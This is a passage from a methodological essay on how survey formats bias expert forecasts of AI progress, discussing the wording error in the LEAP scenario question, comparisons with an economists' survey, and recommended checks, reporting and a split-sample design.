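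This support is limited, however, because Suleymanov needed a new λ for each forced split. The split among three ranges is hardly a test, since its λ was close to zero and almost any set of beliefs would have fitted equally well. Every student was also thinking about the same coin, whose probabilities can be calculated. A forecast about society in 2040 has no such calculation to keep answers steady across formats.

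The time respondents spend may matter too. LEAP's experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey, while the survey by Karger and colleagues took eight hours on average. Someone who works on a forecast for hours may well form a real belief, even if they had none at the start. But they formed it while reading the survey's background material and scenarios, so it isn't the belief they would have reached without that material.

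Researchers can check for this failure by asking the same people the same question again a few weeks later. Large changes with no relevant news suggest that people are building a new answer each time. In that case, the analyst can still use a model to predict how similar people would answer in a new format, if the model has made such predictions accurately before, but shouldn't describe its output as what experts really think.

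### The LEAP scenario question

No correction helps if respondents answered a different question from the one the analyst has in mind. The best-documented case in AI forecasting is from the first wave of the LEAP panel, in 2025. Murphy and colleagues asked what percentage of the panelists would choose each of three options, slow, moderate or rapid progress, as the best match for the level of AI progress at the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to measure these percentages by surveying the panel in December 2030.

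When the institute released the report in November 2025, the researchers wrote in the main text that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In a footnote, they instead described the answers as the probability that panelists would choose each scenario, and in the executive summary, as a forecast of what the average panelist would say.

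titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, set out the problem the following month in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The question has three possible readings, and someone who thinks rapid progress is 23 percent likely should answer them differently:

| What the respondent thinks the question asks | Best answer (%) |
|---|---|
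| How likely is rapid progress? | 23 |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the panel's most common choice? | 36 |
| What percentage of panelists will choose "rapid"? | 35 |

For the second reading, titotal supposes that the panel has a 90 percent chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a 20 percent chance if it isn't. The answer is 0.23 × 90 + 0.77 × 20, or about 36 percent. If the panel has a 10 percent chance of being wrong in either case, the answer is about 28 percent. The answer is 23 percent only if the respondent trusts the panel completely or expects its two kinds of error to cancel out.

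For the third reading, suppose that 49 people on a panel of 57 would choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 11 would if it isn't. (The post gives the second number as 13 in one place, but its results follow from 11.) The expected number is about 20 people, or 35 percent of the panel. That is the best answer if the score penalizes squared error, as titotal reports LEAP's does. If the score penalized absolute error, the best answer would be 11 people, or 19 percent, because that is the more likely result.

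Yarrow Bouchard first noticed the mistake and wrote about it in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025). Bouchard's example is a survey that asks what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull, in Iceland, has erupted again. Nearly all of them will agree, so the true figure will be close to 0 or 100. Bouchard thought that someone who sees a 51 percent chance of an eruption should therefore answer 100, but under the squared penalty the best answer is 51. To see this, respondents would have to know the scoring rule and work through it, and titotal doubts that people do this in the middle of a long survey.

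#### A pull that isn't one

The literal reading creates a particular trap for recovery. Suppose an expert believes rapid progress has probability p, and expects one panelist in five to misjudge the outcome, with the mistakes divided equally between the two wrong scenarios. If progress is rapid, 80 percent of the panel will choose "rapid," and if it isn't, 10 percent will. The expected percentage is

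80 × p + 10 × (1 − p) = 70 × p + 10.

This is exactly the weighted average with a λ of 0.7 and a default of one third. The expert answered honestly and felt no pull from the format, but the answer looks the same as one the format had pulled toward equal shares.

A split-sample test might not reveal the difference. If the form listed four scenarios and the expert still expected one panelist in five to be wrong, the mistakes would be spread over three scenarios, and the answers would move toward 25 percent instead of 33 percent. A real pull toward the default would also move them toward 25 percent.

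The meaning of the 23 percent is therefore very uncertain, even if the format had no influence. If every expert answered literally, the average belief in rapid progress depends on how accurate they expected the panel to be. It was 23 percent if they expected a flawless panel, about 19 percent if they expected one panelist in five to be wrong, and about 6 percent if they expected a panel like titotal's, in which 49 of 57 people would choose "rapid" if progress were rapid and 11 would if it were not.

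At least one respondent, the superforecaster David Mathers, misread the question. He wrote in the comments on Bouchard's post that he thought he was supposed to give the chance that each scenario would win the most votes. He concluded that the question was too confusing to be useful, though he still thought the answers provided weak evidence about what experts believe. The question is three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and doesn't end with a reminder of what respondents should estimate. Since even the researchers described it in several ways, some respondents probably interpreted it differently from others.

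#### What the institute's researchers replied

Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, initially defended presenting the answers as probabilities. Nobody can objectively settle which scenario came true, so the panel's later judgment serves as a substitute for the truth, which lets the institute reward accurate forecasts. Murphy agreed that the report should have explained this more clearly.

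Ezra Karger defended the approach with an imaginary panelist, Bob, who will say that progress is rapid whatever happens. Bob can still make a useful forecast of what his peers will say, and a researcher can reward him for getting it right. titotal answered that a single question can't separate a forecast of progress from a forecast of the panel's answers. An answer of 50 percent might come from someone who thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and trusts the panel, or from someone who thinks the panelists will choose at random.

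Both have a point, because they want the question for different purposes. Karger's argument is a good reason to ask for a forecast that someone can score, but not to present that forecast as the expert's own belief about AI, as the original text did. Karger also argued that the error changed little, because each of the report's five main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted this for the report as a whole, but pointed out that few of its 18 questions were about AI progress in general and that readers often quote single findings.

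By December 2, 2025, the institute had corrected the wording of the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23 percent of LEAP panelists will say that the state of AI most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately, but it can't show which question people had in mind when they answered.

#### Was "slow" already fast?

Bouchard originally objected to the scenarios themselves. In the slow scenario, AI can by 2030 do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, produce a song as good as a major label's, and control household robots that load a dishwasher with occasional help. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and put its chance at well under 0.1 percent. She pointed out that forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until mid-2032, although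 their definition was more demanding. If the lowest of three options is already ambitious, it may lead respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would.

Others read the same scenario differently. In the original summary, Murphy and colleagues called it a plateau close to current levels, and Murphy said that some panelists thought AI had already reached it. Benjamin Tereick, who had recommended a major grant for the institute, also thought most of the abilities in the scenario were close to what AI could do in 2025. Murphy and Tereick both noted that respondents only had to pick the best-matching scenario, and Murphy agreed to add that qualification to the results.

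Tereick offered two arguments that the scenarios had not distorted the answers much. Other questions in the survey allowed very low forecasts, so a large distortion should have produced inconsistent answers. The experts also gave the slow scenario only 28 percent, which suggests that most of them didn't see it as hard to reach. Bouchard replied that people could have cited a high percentage as reassurance just as easily, and that only a second version of the question could settle the matter.

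The 28 percent is below the default of 33 percent, and under the weighted average, a pull toward the default can't turn an average belief above 33 percent into a report below it. So if most panelists privately agreed with Bouchard that even the slow scenario was out of reach, a pull toward equal shares can't explain why their answers didn't show it. In that case, either the scenarios must have changed what the panelists believed or the panelists must have misread the question. Both are possible, and Bouchard is right that a single version can't exclude them. Tereick's comparison with the other questions is also worth making, but he and Bouchard based it only on impressions.

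### Comparing the two scenario surveys

Karger and colleagues used similar scenarios for 2030 in their survey of economists and other groups. The economists thought rapid progress was less likely than the LEAP experts appeared to (14 percent versus 23 percent) and slow progress more likely (39 percent versus 28 percent).

Both surveys list three scenarios, so the default is 33 percent in each and can't explain the gap. But the questions differ. LEAP asked for percentages of panelists, while Karger and colleagues asked for probabilities, which they describe as the probabilities that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match. An expert who expects the panel to disagree should give less extreme answers to LEAP's version.

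We can estimate how much this might matter by treating the economists' averages as beliefs and calculating what answers those beliefs would have produced on LEAP's question. In the last two columns, we assume that one panelist in five misjudges the outcome. One column splits the mistakes equally between the two wrong scenarios, while the other assumes that panelists only confuse neighboring scenarios, such as moderate and rapid.

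| Scenario | LEAP experts (%) | Economists (%) | Economists, mistakes spread equally (%) | Economists, neighbors confused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 28 | 38.6 | 37.0 | 35.6 |
| Moderate | 49 | 47.4 | 43.2 | 48.4 |
| Rapid | 23 | 14.0 | 19.8 | 15.9 |

Assuming the mistakes are spread equally accounts for most of the gap on rapid progress, but it moves moderate progress further from LEAP's figure. Assuming neighboring scenarios are confused gets moderate progress right but leaves most of the gap on rapid progress. Neither assumption comes close on slow progress. The wording of the question may have contributed to the difference, but it can't explain all of it, at least in these simple versions.

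The respondents also differed. LEAP's panel was about 40 percent computer scientists and 10 percent economists, while the 14 percent figure comes from 69 economists. But experts from different fields gave similar forecasts within LEAP, so field alone probably doesn't explain the gap. The two projects also recruited differently, and people who agree to join a monthly panel on AI may take fast progress more seriously than economists who agree to a single survey.

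The timing also differed, since LEAP began in June 2025 and the economists answered between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger and colleagues paid experts $100 an hour for at least five hours, asked them to revise inconsistent forecasts, and weighted the economists by experience and region. They report that the revisions and weighting made little difference to the main results, but the effect of paying experts to spend hours on their forecasts is unknown. Because all these things changed at once, nobody can say how much of the nine-point gap on rapid progress comes from format.

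The surveys' common findings are more reliable than the gap between them. In both, experts gave moderate progress the most probability and rapid progress the least. How people read the question is still a problem, however. In the institute's own summary of the later survey, Karger and colleagues write that economists see a 14 percent chance of the rapid scenario "materializing," although the question was about what a panel would judge.

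### A short list of checks

Before publishing recovered beliefs, an analyst can work through these steps, starting with the cheapest:

1. Ask a few respondents to restate the question, and read the explanations others wrote. If they describe different questions, publish the answers beside the exact wording and don't invert them.
2. Count the answers at 0, at 100 and at the default, and work out how far they could move the mean.
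3. Ask some people the same question again after a few weeks, to see whether they have a stable answer.
4. Put one identical follow-up question to everyone. If the answers depend on which version people saw earlier, the categories probably changed their beliefs.
5. Compare people who are sure of their answers with people who aren't. If the unsure ones stay closer to the default, don't use one λ for all of them.
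6. Use the recovered beliefs and λ to predict the answers to a format that played no part in the recovery. If the prediction fails, report only the order of the outcomes and any limits that the raw answers support.

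## Designing and reporting a survey that limits the pull

A survey designer can keep the pull toward default answers small, measure it, and publish enough information for readers to correct for it, but no known format removes it. Most of these steps require more time from each respondent or reduce the sample size, and both time and respondents are scarce in surveys of AI experts.

### Choosing the outcomes

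Fox and Clemen point out that analysts have considerable discretion over which outcomes to list. A designer who sees results before choosing the list could, even unintentionally, pick one that gives the expected answer. Registering the list in advance prevents this and takes little effort, but the designer can't fix a bad category later. Piloting the list first with people who won't take part in the main survey reduces that risk.

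The designer should also explain why the survey divides the outcomes as it does. *How Many Alternatives?* (2009) argues that the right division is open to dispute in many practical predictions, and it considers letting a decision-maker's preferences settle the matter. For example, a labor ministry that would expand retraining only under rapid AI progress needs only two options, rapid progress and everything else. Separating slow from moderate progress would change the default answer without giving the ministry any information it would act on.

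Choosing the number of outcomes so that the default matches the expected answer would make the designer's guess look like a consensus. With ten outcomes, the default is 10 percent. The format wouldn't move an expert who already believes 10 percent, but it would pull experts who believe 2 or 30 percent toward 10.

Wording matters even when a question doesn't list possible answers. Ding and Feldman give the example of a competition winner's score. Asking whether the score is below 50 suggests two possibilities, while asking whether it is between 50 and 100 tends to suggest three. Likewise, "between 2030 and 2040" probably suggests three periods, and "by 2040" only two.

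For a continuous quantity, the designer can ask for percentiles instead of listing outcomes. Karger and colleagues asked for the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of economic growth, a format with no default of 1/n. Other influences may still affect the answers, as the unexplained gap between AI researchers' dates and probabilities suggests.

### Giving random groups different formats

A split-sample test requires at least one event whose meaning stays the same across groups while its default answer changes. Splitting the sample leaves fewer respondents in each group, and in a repeated survey it also interrupts the trend unless one group keeps the old format.

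Averaging the groups' answers doesn't cancel the pull if both formats push answers in the same direction. If experts believe the probability is 10 percent but the two groups report 20 and 12.5 percent, the average is 16.25 percent, which is further off than the lower answer alone.

A subsample should answer a yes-or-no question about every outcome, since the amount by which their probabilities add up to more than 100 percent gives an estimate of λ. Randomizing the order of these questions and putting others between them may reduce carryover and make it harder for respondents to notice that the answers belong together, though the extra questions make the survey longer.

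### Letting people express very small probabilities

If a survey accepts only whole percentages, an expert who thinks an event has a 1 in 10,000 chance has to answer either 0% or 1%, which is 100 times too high. An answer box that accepts decimals or "1 in X" is an easy fix.

It is less clear whether a survey should show examples of known probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, estimates of extinction risk fell sharply when the question asked for odds and also listed such examples. Readers of *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* disagreed about the cause. One suspected the examples, several of which were very low probabilities. Another thought the switch to odds would be enough to explain the drop, because people see odds in lotteries and percentages in elections.

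The first reader proposed swapping the examples between the two answer formats. One group would answer in percentages after seeing examples of very small probabilities, such as a 0.0003 percent lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and the other would answer in odds after seeing larger ones, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If the examples affect answers more than the format does, the percentage group should give lower estimates. Without such a test, it is safer to leave the examples out.

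In a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, Morris describes another method, asking respondents whether a risk is higher or lower than a comparison such as being struck by lightning. Respondents then don't have to write a tiny number, but the comparison could itself act as an anchor, so the designer should vary it at random. A reader of that post suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and then narrowing it down. Respondents would then be choosing from a list of options again, and the inflation experiments suggest that their answers will depend on where the list begins and ends.

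Morris raises another problem, which no scale solves. Asking people about a tiny probability may change their belief about it, because they often treat it as zero until someone asks them to think about it and then give it too much weight.

### Allowing ranges and "don't know"

A "don't know" option keeps people who have no forecast from adding a default number to the average, but it also gives busy experts an easy way to skip hard questions, and those who still answer may be unusually opinionated. A compromise is to ask everyone for a number and then offer a box labeled "I have no real view on this." The analyst can publish the average with and without the people who ticked the box, and use follow-up questions to interpret answers of 50 percent.

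Asking for ranges shows which respondents are least sure, and so probably most affected by the pull, though it doesn't remove the pull. Karger and colleagues asked economists for percentiles of growth but only one probability for each AI scenario, so we can't tell from their data whether those who were least sure about the scenarios also spread their probabilities most evenly across them.

### What knowledge and corrections can do

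See, Fox and Rottenstreich showed people series of colored shapes that appeared with different frequencies. When people later judged how likely each feature was, their answers fell between the true frequency and an equal share for each option. The pull toward equal shares was weaker among people who felt more confident about what they had learned, though not when the question made the number of options especially prominent.

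In the sampling model by Zhu and colleagues, λ on a three-outcome question rises from 0.63 to 0.87 when an expert imagines 20 possible futures instead of five. A survey could ask half its respondents to write down several possible futures first and check whether their answers are less even than the other half's. But the extra futures help only if they contain real information, and AI experts can't observe the 2030s repeatedly the way the participants observed shapes.

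Training respondents to recognize the bias may not be enough, given that Fox and Clemen found it among leading decision analysts.

Prava and colleagues designed their correction for continuous quantities and for online surveys or workbooks, where no interviewer is present to question an odd answer. Suppose a survey divides future economic growth into four ranges, and an expert writes 30 percent for one range and then 15 percent for the next. Suppose also that the model gives the belief a weight of 0.7, the 25 percent default 0.2 and the previous answer 0.1. The recovered belief for the second range is

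(15 − 0.2 × 25 − 0.1 × 30) ÷ 0.7 = 10 percent.

This example includes only one of the two carryover anchors in their model. The correction depends on good estimates of the weights, so it needs the same variation in question formats as a split-sample test.

### Coherence checks

Karger and colleagues ran an unusually thorough set of checks on their survey of economists and other groups. Besides checking that scenario probabilities totaled 100 percent, they flagged a person's forecasts if:

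- the overall forecast was very far from the one implied by the person's scenario probabilities and scenario forecasts
- the overall forecast was outside the range of the three scenario forecasts
- the forecasts didn't rise or fall steadily from slow to rapid progress
- the person expected AI to push an outcome in the opposite direction from more than 85 percent of participants
- the direction of AI's effect differed between 2030 and 2050
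- a number was implausible, such as annual growth above 30 percent
- unemployment and the shares of three types of jobs totaled more than 100 percent

The researchers emailed the flagged experts and superforecasters, explained the check and invited them to revise their answers. Revising was optional, and people who spent substantial time on the review could receive another $50. If someone's overall forecast stayed outside the range of their scenario forecasts, the researchers dropped that person's forecasts for that outcome and year.

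The results changed little. Economists' median forecast of growth to 2030 under rapid progress fell from 3.5 to 3.3 percent. The researchers didn't contact respondents from the general public, so they had no chance to fix mistakes. The main growth chart kept only 261 of these 401 respondents, compared with 64 of 69 economists.

These checks catch typing errors and contradictions well, but they can't detect a drift toward equal shares. Someone who writes one third for each of three scenarios passes, and so does someone whose answers are pulled only partway there, because mixing any valid set of probabilities with equal shares gives another valid set that still totals 100 percent.

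Only the first flag compares the scenario probabilities with other answers, and its threshold is very loose. The implied figure must differ from the overall forecast by more than five times that forecast. If someone forecasts growth of 2.5 percent, the flag applies only when the implied figure is above 15 percent or below −10 percent.

Even a much tighter threshold would fail to detect drift toward equal probabilities. The median economist forecast growth to 2030 of 2.0 percent under slow progress, 2.6 percent under moderate progress and 3.3 percent under rapid progress. Weighting these forecasts by the economists' average scenario probabilities gives 2.47 percent, close to their overall median of 2.5 percent. Weighting them equally gives 2.63 percent. The two sets of probabilities differ by 19 percentage points on rapid progress, but the resulting growth forecasts differ by less than 0.2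 points.

Some checks can distort the answers. Telling people that 85 percent of participants disagree with them may push them toward the consensus. Asking people to make their probabilities for separate yes-or-no questions total 100 percent would erase the excess used to estimate λ. Researchers should therefore keep the original answers and estimate the pull from those.

### What to publish

1. The exact question, with everything respondents saw beside it.
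2. The default next to each result, added up wherever a headline combines several outcomes.
3. The full distribution of answers, including the number at 0, at 100 and at the default.
4. Separate results for each format, before any averaging.
5. Corrected figures as a range over plausible values of λ, with the formula used.
6. Anonymous original answers and the code, so that readers can try other assumptions.

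The appendix to the economists' survey shows why the first item matters. The question was about what a panel would choose, but the instructions also told respondents to select the scenario that best represented their own views.

Respondents also saw the preliminary averages from the LEAP panel. The table sets these beside the default and the economists' answers.

| Scenario | Default (%) | Average shown to respondents (%) | Economists' average (%) | Middle half of economists (%) |
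|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 33.3 | 29.8 | 38.6 | 17–60 |
| Moderate | 33.3 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 32–65 |
| Rapid | 33.3 | 22.3 | 14.0 | 7–20 |

The economists' average for moderate progress is within a point of the LEAP figure they saw. That could be a coincidence, since their other two averages are eight or nine points from the corresponding figures. But because the economists had seen the LEAP figure, the two surveys' agreement on moderate progress isn't independent evidence. For rapid progress, the default and the displayed figure are both above the economists' average, so either could have raised it. Showing the LEAP figures to only a random half of the respondents would have measured the figures' influence.

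Adamczewski argues for publishing the distribution. In his reanalysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median expert gives full automation a 20 percent chance of being feasible by 2048, but the middle half of experts range from 1 to 60 percent. He also recommends giving at least two points, such as 20 percent by 2048 and 80 percent by 2103, instead of reducing the forecast to one year. His public code lets readers change the main assumptions, and the same approach would work equally well for λ.

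### A plan for 300 experts

Suppose researchers ask experts how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress are by the end of 2032. If λ is 0.75, showing half the sample a fourth scenario would lower that half's average forecast for rapid progress by only about two percentage points, which is too small a difference to detect with 300 respondents.

A better plan is to keep the number of lines the same and vary which scenario takes up most of them, much as the inflation experiments did. The researchers define three levels of slow progress and three of rapid progress, register the definitions, and randomly assign people to versions of the question.

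| Group | People | Question | Default for rapid progress (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | Forced split: three levels of slow, moderate, rapid | 20 |
| B | 100 | Forced split: slow, moderate, three levels of rapid | 60 |
| C | 100 | A yes-or-no question about each scenario, on separate pages | 50 |

The main comparison is between the totals for rapid progress in groups A and B. The default for moderate progress is 20 percent in both groups, so a large difference between their forecasts for moderate progress would suggest that something other than the default affected the answers.

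The smallest difference that a test has an 80 percent chance of detecting, at the usual 5 percent significance level, is roughly

2.8 × standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. The middle half of the economists gave rapid progress between 7 and 20 percent, which would imply a standard deviation of about 10 points if the answers followed a bell curve. Some people will give much higher answers, so 15 is safer. The result is 2.8 × 15 × √(2/100), or about 6 points. For slow progress, where the economists disagreed far more, it would be about 13.

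If experts believe the chances of slow, moderate and rapid progress are 40, 50 and 10 percent and λ is 0.75, the weighted average predicts that rapid progress will get 12.5 percent in group A and 22.5 percent in group B. The test would almost certainly detect that gap. The power rule predicts 12.4 and 17.6 percent (assuming the levels within each scenario are equally likely), and the test would detect this smaller gap about 70 percent of the time. Finding no difference would therefore be evidence against a strong pull but not against a mild one.

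Group C provides a separate estimate of λ. If individual totals have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average total will be accurate to within about 6 points, which makes the estimate of λ accurate to within about 0.12 under the weighted average. The default for the question about moderate progress may not be 50 percent, because a scenario between two others could bring three possibilities to mind. A total of 111 percent gives a λ of 0.78 if every default is 50 percent, but 0.67 if the default for moderate progress is 33 percent.

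Everyone should end with the same question, such as one asking for a best estimate of the longest software job AI will be able to do in 2032. Comparing the groups' answers would help check whether the three lines about rapid progress changed beliefs in group B. The plan's main drawback is that no group sees the plain three-scenario question, so the results can't extend an earlier series.

A results paragraph might read as follows. All of its numbers are invented.

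> Experts gave rapid progress an average of 13 percent in group A (default 20) and 21 percent in group B (default 60), a difference of 8 points (95 percent confidence interval 4 to 12). Moderate progress, which had a default of 20 in both groups, averaged 39 percent in group A and 40 percent in group B. Best estimates on the final question did not differ detectably between the groups. Under the weighted average, λ is about 0.8 (range 0.7 to 0.9) and the average belief in rapid progress is 11 percent (7 to 15). Under the power rule, applied to group averages, λ is about 0.66 (0.5 to 0.8) and the belief is 10 percent (5 to 14). Both models predict that group C would average 19 percent on the yes-or-no question about rapid progress, and it averaged 20. The data do not favor either model, so the corrected estimate is 5 to 15 percent. These ranges include uncertainty about λ but not sampling error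 in the overall level of the answers.
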